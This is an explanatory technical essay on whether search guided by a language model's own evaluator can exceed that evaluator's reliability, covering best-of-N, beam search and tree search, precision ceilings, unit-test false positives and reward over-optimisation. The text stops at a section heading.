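# Whether Search Guided by a Model's Own Evaluator Can Exceed That Evaluator's Reliability

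## What it would mean for search to exceed its evaluator

A language model can write many full or partial answers to the same question, and a scoring procedure can then select which to keep. Researchers call this test-time search because the extra computation happens while the model is in use and doesn't change its weights.

An early case, and still one of the simplest, involves grade-school arithmetic. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each problem. A second network from the same family, trained to estimate the probability that a solution is correct, ranked them, and the system returned the top one. This is close to a model choosing among its own answers, except that the two networks were separate. Cobbe and colleagues separated them to keep the solution-writing network from overfitting,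 but noted that they could in principle be combined.

Later systems do combine them. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) has Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 responses to a question, then judge whether each response is correct 50 times. It selects the response with the highest average score, and the same model settles near-ties by comparing responses head to head. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) has one model write 64 proofs of a theorem and 64 critiques of each proof, then use the critiques to rewrite the best-scoring proofs, for up to 16 rounds.

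The *generator* is the model that proposes candidates, and the *evaluator* is whatever scores or accepts them. Terms vary between papers; *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses "proposer" and "verifier". *Search* is the procedure that uses the evaluator's scores to decide which candidates to keep and which to extend. *Self-evaluation* is when one model fills both roles, as in the Gemini and DeepSeek cases. The *true reward* is the quality or correctness that people want. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) writes it as $r^*$ and the evaluator's estimate of it as $\hat r$. The distinction matters because the search procedure has access only to $\hat r$.

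Whether search can produce an answer more reliable than the evaluator that picked it depends on what the search does, what sort of evaluator it uses, and what "reliable" means.

### Best-of-N, beam search and Monte Carlo tree search

The arithmetic example used *best-of-N*. This method draws N complete answers independently from the generator, scores each with the evaluator, and returns the one with the highest score. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out that it requires no knowledge of how a solution breaks into steps. All N samples can also be generated in parallel.

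*Beam search* works on unfinished solutions. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes it as alternating between expansion and pruning. Suppose the search keeps four partial solutions at a time (the beam width) and the generator writes five possible next steps for each. The evaluator scores the 20 continuations, the search keeps the four with the best accumulated scores and discards the rest, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. The search then outputs the finished solution with the highest accumulated score. Best-of-N is the special case in which the whole solution counts as a single step; *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) calls it beam search of depth one. Beam search never returns to a discarded branch, so one bad early score can lose a correct solution.

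*Monte Carlo tree search* can return to a branch that it has neglected. It began in computer Go, and Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, describe the language-model version in the same four phases as the original. The search repeats them many times over:

1. Selection. Starting from the problem statement, walk down the tree of partial solutions, at each point *s* taking the step *a* with the largest value of

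$$Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated reward from taking that step, $N(s)$ counts the visits to *s*, $N(s,a)$ counts the times the search has taken *a* there, and *c* is a constant that sets how much to explore.

2. Expansion. At the edge of the tree, the generator writes one or more new next steps.
3. Simulation. The generator plays the solution out to its end and the result receives a reward. Many systems skip the playing out and ask a learned evaluator for an estimate instead.
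4. Backpropagation. The search passes the result up the path and revises Q at every earlier choice.

The square root in the selection formula sends the search back to neglected branches. Suppose one step averages 0.6 after ten visits and another averages 0.5 after two. With *c* = 1, the formula gives about 1.10 for the first and 1.61 for the second, so the search visits the second next. With *c* = 0.1, the values are 0.65 and 0.61, so the search stays with the first.

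The rule for combining results on the way up the tree is called *backup*. The usual rule takes the average of everything below a node. The maximum suits problems where one success is enough, and the minimum is used for the opponent's turns in a two-player game. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) associates averaging with mathematics, the maximum with code that a test suite can check, and the minimum with question answering from retrieved documents, where a chain of inference is only as reliable as its weakest step. The choice of backup rule determines whether errors in the individual evaluations tend to cancel or accumulate.

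### What does the scoring

An *outcome reward model* is an evaluator that scores a finished solution. Developers normally train it on solutions labelled right or wrong by the final answer alone, so a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is labelled correct. A *process reward model* scores every step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one on steps that human labellers had marked positive, negative or neutral, and scored each whole solution by multiplying its step probabilities. A ten-step solution with a probability of 0.95 at every step therefore scores about 0.60.

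A *value function* instead estimates how well things will turn out from a given partial solution or board position. A step can be correct and still not help, as when a student expands a bracket she should have left alone. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) makes this its main objection to guiding a search with ordinary reward models, which can fail to account for where an incomplete path is heading. In practice, an evaluator's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Snell and colleagues call their evaluator a process reward model, but they trained it on how often the generator went on to succeed from each step, so its scores estimate that particular generator's future success.

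A *judge model* is a language model that evaluates a candidate in words, sometimes adding a grade. Most self-evaluation uses a judge model. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) classes judge models as generative verifiers because they write a critique, whereas a reward model produces only a number. DeepSeek's judge, for example, lists the faults it finds in a proof and then gives a score of 1, 0.5 or 0.

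*External checks* get their verdict from outside any model, such as by running the code, passing a formal proof through a proof checker, or applying the rules of a game. Only some of these checks are close to infallible, though people tend to treat them all that way. Barring bugs, a proof checker will not accept an invalid derivation, but a test suite will pass a wrong program if none of its tests catches the error. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) lists unit tests alongside judge models and reward models as verifiers that accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

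### Measuring an evaluator's reliability

One common measure is *accuracy on pairs*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports it under its statistical name, the area under the ROC curve. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect evaluator gets 1. This measure can overstate how well an evaluator picks correct answers, for two reasons. First, if the pairs mix candidates from different problems, an evaluator can do well just by giving high scores to everything written about easy problems, which doesn't help it choose between two answers to the same hard problem. Second, choosing from a large pool is much harder than choosing from a pair. If only one solution in a hundred is correct, an evaluator that is right on nine pairs in ten will still rank about ten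 wrong solutions above it, on average.

For evaluators that accept or reject candidates, the usual measures are the *true-positive rate*, the share of correct candidates that the evaluator accepts, and the *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong candidates that it accepts. Both are needed because an evaluator that accepts everything has a perfect true-positive rate but also accepts every wrong candidate.

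Theoretical work often uses *average error* instead. Huang and colleagues define it for a problem *x* as

$$\varepsilon^2(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y))^2\right]$$

the mean squared gap between the evaluator's score and the true reward, over answers *y* that the generator ordinarily writes. The last condition is easy to pass over. Search does not return an ordinary answer. It returns the one with an unusually high score, and an evaluator can have a small average error while being badly wrong about exactly those answers.

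Lightman and colleagues grade a reward model by running best-of-N with it and counting how often the selected solution is correct. This is a sensible way to compare two reward models. But if an evaluator's reliability is defined as the accuracy of the search that uses it, then search cannot exceed its evaluator by definition. Testing whether it can requires measuring the evaluator separately from the search.

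### Three comparisons

"Search does better than its evaluator" can then mean any of these, and people often run them together:

1. The searched answer is better than a single sample from the generator.
2. The searched answer is better than the choice the evaluator would make without looking ahead.
3. The searched answer is correct more often than the evaluator's verdicts are.

Beating a single sample is the least demanding standard, and it does not compare search with the evaluator. Iyengar splits the probability of success into two factors: the probability that some candidate is correct, and the probability that the system selects a correct one if it exists. The first factor is *coverage*. If each sample is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, coverage after N samples is $1-(1-p)^N$, so a generator that is right one time in twenty has a more than 99% chance of producing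 a correct answer in 100 samples. (Huang and colleagues use "coverage" for something else, a ratio of probabilities.) Search then beats a single sample if the evaluator picks better than chance. Over-optimisation, in which selection is so strong that the score keeps rising while the true reward falls, can prevent this. When a generator evaluates its own answers, the accuracy it gains by using those judgements to filter or reweight the answers is the *generation-verification gap*.

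Search can beat the evaluator's immediate choice only by looking ahead. Without search, a chess program with a fixed value function scores the position after each legal move and plays the move with the highest score. With search, it applies the same value function to positions several moves further on and backs up the results. Any difference in strength therefore comes from the look-ahead and the backup rule. The same comparison makes sense for a model that builds a proof step by step. It is trivial for best-of-N because the candidates are already complete, so search has nothing to look ahead to and makes the same choice as the evaluator.

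The phrase "exceed its evaluator" most naturally suggests a comparison with the evaluator's own verdicts, but that comparison is also the hardest to pin down. In an invented example, a generator is right 30% of the time, and an evaluator accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. Of 100 candidates, the evaluator accepts 27 of the 30 correct ones and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so its verdicts are right in 83 cases (27 correct acceptances and 56 correct rejections). A system that returns one of the 41 accepted candidates at random is right 66% of the time (27 out of 41). That is more than twice as reliable as a single sample from the generator, but much less reliable than the evaluator's verdicts.

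If the evaluator stays the same but the generator improves until it is right 70% of the time, the evaluator accepts 63 correct candidates and 6 wrong ones out of 100. Its verdicts are right 87% of the time and the searched answer is right 91% of the time, so search now exceeds the evaluator, reversing the earlier result even though the evaluator's error rates have not changed. The share of accepted candidates that are correct, 66% in the first case and 91% in the second, is the *precision ceiling*. Drawing more samples does not raise it. To get past it, a system needs a stricter or better-informed verdict, which repeated judging, panels of judges and external checks are meant to supply. Retraining on the results of search complicates all three comparisons because it changes the generator and perhaps the evaluator too, so each comparison must then specify whether it uses the old evaluator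 or the new one as the standard.

### The puzzle

Game programs such as AlphaGo Zero play far better with search than without it, although the evaluations that guide their search come from an imperfect network. This seems to conflict with Lightman and colleagues' claim that a system which searches with a reward model is "only as reliable as the reward model itself". The reasoning behind that claim seems sound. If an evaluator scores a certain kind of wrong solution as right, then drawing more samples produces more solutions of that kind to choose from, and the procedure never checks them against the true reward.

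Search can reasonably be defended even for word problems. In its public summary of the arithmetic work, OpenAI argues that checking a solution is often simpler than producing one, so a model may be better at judging solutions than at writing them. That would explain an improvement over a single sample, but not how look-ahead could improve on the model's own judgment.

The rules of Go determine exactly which position follows a move and who has won at the end, whereas most reasoning in words has no such rules. Every line that a Go program searches to the end therefore adds a fact that the network did not supply. In the language-model version, the generator writes the next steps, and a task-specific reward stands in for winning and losing. If that reward comes from a proof checker, the comparison with Go is fairly close. If it is the same model's opinion of its own work, the search adds no outside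 fact. Any gain from looking ahead must then have another source, perhaps that solutions are easier to judge once they are further along, or that averaging many evaluations reduces the errors that differ between them, though not the errors they all share.

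## Accept-or-reject evaluators and the ceiling they set

In the simplest kind of search, the generator writes a complete answer, the evaluator accepts or rejects it, and the system keeps sampling until an answer passes or the budget runs out. Systems that write code often work this way, with unit tests as the evaluator. The process is so simple that the reliability of the returned answer follows from three numbers. These numbers also explain why extra sampling could not raise the precision ceilings of 66% and 91% in the earlier example.

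### The success formula

Suppose the generator answers a given question correctly with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, and the evaluator has true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$. An attempt is correct and passes with probability $a = tp$. An attempt passes, whether or not it is correct, with probability $s = a + f(1-p)$.

Suppose the system draws $N$ answers and returns one of the accepted ones at random, and suppose that returning nothing counts as a failure. The evaluator accepts at least one of the $N$ answers with probability $1-(1-s)^N$. Any accepted answer is correct with probability $a/s$, and the system has no way to tell accepted answers apart. The probability of returning a correct answer is therefore

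$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Iyengar proves this by giving every candidate a random arrival time, so that choosing at random among accepted answers is equivalent to taking the earliest one. Stopping at the first acceptance is therefore as accurate as drawing a large batch, and it takes $1/s$ attempts on average.

The number of samples appears only in the second factor, which approaches 1. Success rises to $a/s$, the precision ceiling, and stays there. The ceiling is easier to interpret as odds:

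$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{wrong}} \text{ among accepted answers} = \frac{t}{f}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

By Bayes' rule, the evaluator's acceptance of an answer multiplies the generator's odds of being right by $t/f$. This happens only once per answer, however many others the system draws. If $f$ is zero, the ceiling is 100% and a low $t$ only slows the search. If $f$ is above zero, no amount of compute gets the system to 100% on a question that the generator sometimes gets wrong.

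The ceiling is hard to see in short runs. Iyengar shows that the loss after $N$ samples is at most $Nf$, compared with an evaluator that has the same $t$ and no false positives. With a false-positive rate $f$ of 0.5%, the loss after ten samples is at most five percentage points, so the evaluator will look almost perfect in a small experiment.

### An evaluator that is right 80% of the time

If the evaluator is right 80% of the time on both correct and wrong answers, $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.2$. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by four.

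| Solve rate $p$ | Precision ceiling | Average attempts until an acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31% | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 1.4 |

On the hardest of these questions, the system succeeds 8% of the time with one sample, compared with 10% for the generator alone, because the evaluator sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no second attempt. Success rises to 24% with five samples and 31% with twenty. Twenty samples include at least one correct answer 88% of the time, yet the system returns a wrong answer more than twice as often as a right one.

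Given enough samples, the gain over the generator is

$$\frac{a}{s} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(t-f)}{s}$$

which is positive whenever $t$ exceeds $f$. So any evaluator better than chance eventually improves on a single sample, even a poor one: with $t = 0.55$ and $f = 0.45$, a generator that is right half the time rises to 55%.

Beating the evaluator's accuracy is harder. That accuracy is a weighted average of how often its acceptances are right and how often its rejections are right, but search returns only accepted answers. Search therefore exceeds the evaluator's accuracy exactly when acceptances are right more often than rejections. For an evaluator that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers, this happens when $p$ is above one half. The table shows search accuracy both below the evaluator's 80%, at 31%, and above it, at 97%.

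Unequal error rates move the crossing point. In general, search exceeds the evaluator's accuracy when

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2 > \frac{f(1-f)}{t(1-t)}$$

The earlier evaluator accepted 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. Its acceptances and rejections are equally reliable at a solve rate of 57%, and below that rate its rejections are more reliable. If a test suite never rejects a correct program, its acceptances cannot be more reliable than its rejections at any solve rate, because all its rejections are right. This is a problem for repeated sampling, which relies on acceptances and which people mostly use on questions that the generator usually gets wrong.

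### Why an average hides the ceiling

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, and putting the average solve rate into the formula gives the wrong ceiling. Suppose half the questions have a solve rate of 0.9 and half have 0.1, with the same 80% evaluator. The average solve rate is 0.5, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 80%. But the ceiling is 97% on the easy questions and 31% on the hard ones, so the real ceiling for the whole benchmark is their average, 64%. The hard questions account for 96% of the wrong answers the system returns.

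Coverage also grows more slowly when problems vary in difficulty. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, solves competition problems from the MATH dataset 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten samples would give 96% coverage. The measured coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

With thousands of samples per problem, coverage for this model reaches 98%, but majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, stays near 43%. Majority voting doesn't accept or reject individual candidates, so 43% is not a value of $a/s$, but extra samples fail to help for a similar reason. They make the outcome of the vote more certain, and on many problems the most common answer is wrong. On more than half of the benchmark's problems, the model can produce the right answer but the vote does not select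 it.

Averaging the false-positive rate across tasks is just as misleading. If tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong programs on every task, and each task has a solve rate of 0.1, the ceiling is 69%. If the tests instead accept every wrong program on one task in twenty and none on the others, the average rate is still 5% but the ceiling is above 95%. Iyengar found a pattern closer to the second in the public tests of CodeContests, a set of programming-competition problems. The false-positive rate was zero for most tasks and high for a few.

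### Measuring the ceiling with unit tests

Unit tests make the ceiling easy to measure, because a thorough set of tests can identify incorrect programs that a smaller set accepted. HumanEval and MBPP are benchmarks of short Python tasks with a few tests each, and HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many hidden tests to the same tasks. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the original tests as the evaluator and the extended tests as the true reward. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, then measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones. This share is the accuracy a model would reach with unlimited samples.

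A typical false positive comes from a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a function that finds them but rounds them down to integers. The original tests contain only integers, so the function passes.

Models that were less accurate on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests, and the relationship was close to linear across several model families. If a strong model's accuracy on one attempt is higher than a weak model's accuracy among its passing programs, the weak model cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes. Several models in the study fell short of GPT-4o for this reason. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, but these were not rare. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

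Some of these failures are debatable. On one task, a program was counted as wrong because it raised an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list, and the task description may not settle which is right. Some models also never passed the tests on certain tasks, so their ceilings on those tasks are unknown. The models are now old, so the gaps between them are of historical interest, but the inequality that rules out catching up doesn't depend on which models one compares.

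This literature uses "false-positive rate" for two quantities that move in opposite directions as models get stronger. Stroebl and colleagues mean the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which they report is higher for weaker models. Iyengar means the share of *wrong* programs that pass, as in the formula above, and on HumanEval+ this rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o.

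Both can be true because a weak model's wrong programs tend to be so badly wrong that even sparse tests catch them, while a strong model's wrong programs are nearly correct. But the weak model writes so many more wrong programs that the few that pass make up a larger share of all its passing programs. If the weaker model solved 10% of tasks and the stronger one 85% (figures chosen for illustration), Iyengar's two rates would give ceilings of about 88% and 95%.

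Iyengar reports a rank correlation of 0.97 between accuracy and false-positive rate across 17 models and presents the result as a replication. However, the HumanEval and MBPP programs come from Stroebl and colleagues' release, so this part is a reanalysis. The new evidence comes from CodeContests, where Iyengar ran 80,403 programs and found the same ordering across three generators.

Evaluators that give a score behave differently from fixed tests. Iyengar compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 using 19 reward models, each with a fixed passing score. For 16 of the 19, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's. Iyengar then reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, and the difference disappeared, with the larger model's wrong answers passing more often for only 9 of the 19. The reward models had been giving the larger model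 higher scores for right and wrong answers alike. For these evaluators, the effect comes from threshold calibration, at least between these two generators. A developer who changes the generator can correct for it by measuring again and resetting the threshold, which is not possible with a pass-or-fail test suite.

### When a wrong answer costs something

The success formula treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad. This is often false for software, since a program with a hidden bug can do more harm than a missing one. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program 1 point and no program 0, and deducted up to 8 points for a wrong program that passed the tests. They replayed 200 samples per HumanEval task in 1,000 random orders and recorded the average reward for each limit on the number of attempts.

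When the harm from a wrong program was set at four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the harm was set higher, the best limit was sometimes zero, so it was better not to use the model at all. These results assume that computation is free. When the harm was set low, the Code Llama models benefited from many more attempts than Llama 3.1 70B. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this difference.

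There is a best number of attempts because tasks vary in difficulty. On a single task, every attempt has the same chance of being correctly accepted and the same chance of being wrongly accepted, so if one attempt is worth making, so is the next. Across a mix of tasks, the easy ones pass early and leave the pool, so later attempts go increasingly to hard ones.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model of two kinds of task. Using values for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 0.87, and 42% are hard, with a solve rate of 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. The outcome of each successive attempt, as a share of all tasks, is then:

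| Attempt | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 2.5% |

After one round of rejections, 83% of the remaining tasks are hard. From the third attempt on, the system returns more wrong programs than correct ones. If the harm from a wrong program equals the benefit from a correct one, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should stop after one, and if the harm is more than about five times the benefit, it should not attempt the task at all.

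### Making the evaluator stricter

Many evaluators produce a score, and the developer chooses how high it must be for an answer to pass. Raising this threshold lowers both $t$ and $f$. Plotting $t$ against $f$ as the threshold varies gives the ROC curve, and the area under it gives the evaluator's accuracy on pairs. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a given question, the ROC curve and the generator's solve rate determine the accuracy of sampling until an answer passes.

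Suppose the 80% evaluator, on a question with a solve rate of 0.1, uses a stricter threshold at which it accepts 40% of correct answers and 4% of wrong ones. It now multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 10 instead of 4, which raises the ceiling from 31% to 53%. The average number of attempts rises from 3.8 to 13.2. The 31% ceiling therefore applies only to the lenient threshold, and the developer can exceed it by tightening the threshold and using more computation.

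This stops working when further tightening removes correct and wrong answers in equal proportion. Dorner and colleagues show that as the threshold rises and the accepted share shrinks towards zero, accuracy approaches

$$\frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p + (1-p)}$$

where $T'(0)$ is the slope of the ROC curve at its origin, the ratio of correct to wrong acceptances at the strictest thresholds. It plays the part that $t/f$ plays at a fixed threshold. If some threshold lets through correct answers and no wrong ones, accuracy reaches 100%. Selecting the highest-scoring of $N$ answers has the same limit. When the curve is concave, so that each loosening of the threshold admits a worse mix than the one before, sampling until something passes is at least as accurate as selection by highest score for the same average number of samples. It is harder to run in parallel, though, and its cost on any one question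 is unpredictable.

The same analysis implies that accuracy in a small trial doesn't determine accuracy at a larger budget. A low budget forces a lenient threshold, while a high budget permits a strict one, so the two depend on opposite ends of the curve. A second evaluator could match the first at every threshold up to the 80% setting but gain nothing from being stricter. The two would have identical accuracy with budgets of up to 3.8 samples per question, but beyond that the second would stay at 31% while the first climbed to 53%. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy at low budgets is in general compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100% at high ones. Assuming a concave curve rules out a decline but doesn't limit how far accuracy might rise.

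They tested the theory on grade-school and competition mathematics, using Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and judges. For a handful of questions, they scored 1,000 answers each, estimated the ROC curve, and predicted accuracy closely. On the full grade-school test set, 4-billion- and 32-billion-parameter judges gave the same accuracy at small sampling budgets, but the larger judge did better at larger budgets. Comparing the judges with only a few samples per question would therefore have missed the difference.

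*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same accept-if-it-passes rule as a problem of moving probability from the generator's answers to correct ones. Its result for the rule's shortfall depends on $t - f$, known as Youden's index, and agrees with the formula for the gain over the generator. The index alone is a poor guide because the formula also divides by $s$. In the example above, tightening the threshold raises the ceiling even though it lowers the index from 0.60 to 0.36.

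Mukherjee and colleagues mainly add a limit on how far the search may shift probability away from what the generator would ordinarily write. They call this limit coverage, using Huang and colleagues' term for a ratio of probabilities. When the limit is tight, even an ideal search can't concentrate on correct answers, and relaxing the limit improves the ideal search faster than a search with an imperfect evaluator, so the gap between them widens. Relaxing it further lets a good enough evaluator begin to close the gap. Beyond that, relaxing the limit doesn't change the gap. The plain accept-or-reject rule ignores the limit and breaks it whenever the limit is below $1/s$, so Mukherjee and colleagues propose variants that sometimes return an answer the evaluator rejected.

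A developer who cannot improve the evaluator can instead raise the ceiling by raising $p$. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) had a model invent practice problems related to a single hard programming task, then train on them before attempting the task. They compared this with ordinary sampling under artificial evaluators that reject 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong solutions. Training did better at every level, and its lead over the best alternative grew as the evaluator got weaker. With no evaluator, the share of correct submissions rose by 35 percentage points. The method did not help when the original model almost never found the answer.

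### Estimating the ceiling from a pilot

Every quantity in the success formula can be measured in advance on tasks with known answers. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, runs a pilot of typically 8 to 64 samples per task and records whether each sample is correct and whether the evaluator accepts it. From these counts it estimates how solve rates and false-positive rates vary across tasks, pulling noisy estimates for individual tasks towards the overall pattern. It then considers every combination the budget allows of which generators to use, how many samples to draw, how strict to be, and how often to call the evaluator. For each combination, it averages the success formula over the estimated population of tasks, and it selects the one with the highest predicted success.

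Dorner and colleagues show that a curve of accuracy against budget doesn't reveal the ceiling. A labelled pilot avoids this problem by measuring the evaluator's error rates directly, but it can still leave a lot of uncertainty on hard tasks. For example, if an evaluator rejects all of 100 wrong answers, its false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. On a question with a solve rate of 0.01, the ceiling could then be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

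To test the planner, Iyengar calibrated it on half of the tasks in a benchmark and compared its choices on the other half with the best choice in hindsight. Across mathematics, science questions, programming and software repair, the planner came within 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one of these areas. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because even one of its samples exceeded the small budgets.

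The software-repair results show that no single threshold suits every number of attempts. With one attempt per issue, filtering patches with a judge model at a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good patches and there were no others to replace them. The planner used no evaluator for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

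The headline range combines results from different versions of the planner in different settings. On software repair, a version that assumed the same error rates for all tasks lost 2.4 points, while one that let the rates vary between tasks lost 0.3. On CodeContests with real tests, the planner's lead over always using the strongest model was too small to be statistically significant.

Choosing a good option is also easier than predicting the ceiling. On MATH with a simulated evaluator, the planner's worst prediction among the available options was off by 11 points on average, but its choice was only about half a point below the best option, because most of the error affected all the options alike. When Iyengar used the planner to forecast accuracy at 8,192 samples from a pilot of 32, it missed by 1.9 points with simulated evaluators, compared with 7.6 for a power-law curve fitted to the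 pilot. With real tests on CodeContests, the planner's average error was 2.1 points, compared with 2.8 for the power law.

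## How picking the highest score exploits an evaluator's errors

An accept-or-reject system treats all passing answers equally. Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score, which uses more of the evaluator's information. But an answer can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it, and a larger pool contains larger errors as well as better answers. Whether extra samples help depends on whether the highest scores come from better answers or from larger errors.

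### Error that has nothing to do with quality

Suppose the true quality of an answer, $X$, follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The evaluator's score is $X + Z$, where the error $Z$ follows the same bell curve and is independent of $X$. The highest of 100 draws from this curve averages 2.51. Scores have variance 2, so the highest of 100 scores averages $2.51\sqrt{2} = 3.55$. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so each accounts for half of a high score on average, and the selected answer's true quality averages 1.77.

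Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for bell curves. With both means at zero, it is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{score} = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

| N | Expected top score | Expected true quality | With a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
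| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The score is twice the true quality throughout, so the gap between them widens as both rise. The error makes search less efficient, since it takes about 3,000 samples with the noisy evaluator to match the result of 100 samples with a perfect one, but it doesn't make search harmful. A widening gap between score and true quality is therefore not enough to show that a system has sampled too much.

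If an evaluator's errors are independent of answer quality, best-of-N can't do worse on average than a single sample, whatever the distribution of the errors. For a given error, a better answer gets a higher score and is more likely to be selected, so selection favours better answers, even if only slightly. Search can do worse than a single sample only if the errors favour bad answers.

### A rare mistake at the top of the scale

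Suppose 10% of a generator's answers are correct, and one answer in 1,000 is wrong but has a flaw that earns it the top score. The evaluator ranks the remaining wrong answers below all the correct ones. Best-of-N succeeds if the pool contains at least one correct answer and none of the flawed top scorers, which has probability

$$0.999^N - 0.899^N$$

| N | Probability of returning a correct answer |
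|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 44 | 95% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | less than 0.01% |

Success peaks at about N = 44. Beyond about 2,300 samples, the system does worse than if it had returned its first answer. The expected score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only the score would miss this over-optimisation.

The flaw barely affects the usual measures of reliability. This evaluator ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one 99.9% of the time. If it scores ordinary wrong answers 0, correct answers just under 1, and the wrong answers it overrates 1, its average squared error is about 0.001.

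Ranking the answers by score causes the damage. If a system used the same scores only to accept or reject answers, with a pass mark that let through both correct and flawed ones, its precision ceiling would be 99%, and extra samples would never lower it. Best-of-N always picks the highest score, which in effect raises the pass mark as N grows, until only the flawed answers clear it.

### Heavy-tailed error and unusual answers

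A flaw that always earns the top score is a simplified case, but two more realistic kinds of error can also undo the gains from search.

An evaluator's error may have a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus the evaluator's error, and both follow standard bell curves. An answer that scores 10 is then far more likely to have a quality of 5 and an error of 5 than average quality and an error of 10, so a high score is still evidence of quality. Suppose instead that the error exceeds $z$ with probability about $1/z^3$. An error of 10 or more then occurs about once in 1,000 answers, while a quality of even 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million, so almost every answer that scores 10 is an ordinary answer with a large error. As the number of sampled answers, N, grows, the expected quality of the selected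 answer rises at first and then falls back towards the generator's average.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for training. Developers often train a model to raise its score while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure this distance with the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the new and old probabilities of the new model's answers. When the evaluator's error is light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best models reach arbitrarily high true reward. When the error is heavy-tailed, some models reach arbitrarily high scores with no more true reward than the original model.

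In the same work, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of actual reward models, using an optimisation method to look for extreme scores, and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This makes heavy tails a less likely explanation for the declines researchers have measured with reward models. However, they warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy-tailed distributions are common in other applications.

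The other kind of error grows as answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the evaluator's training data, it may learn to reward length without limit, although extra length eventually stops helping. Let $u$ be an answer's length in standard deviations above average, following a bell curve. Suppose the evaluator's score is $u$, while true quality is $u - u^2/5$, which peaks at $u = 2.5$. Picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 answers instead of 100 raises the expected score from 2.51 to 3.85 but lowers the expected quality from 1.21 to 0.87. The evaluator's average error is 0.2 on a single sample and about 3 on the highest-scoring of 10,000, so a test on ordinary answers would miss most of the problem.

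### What a small average error can guarantee

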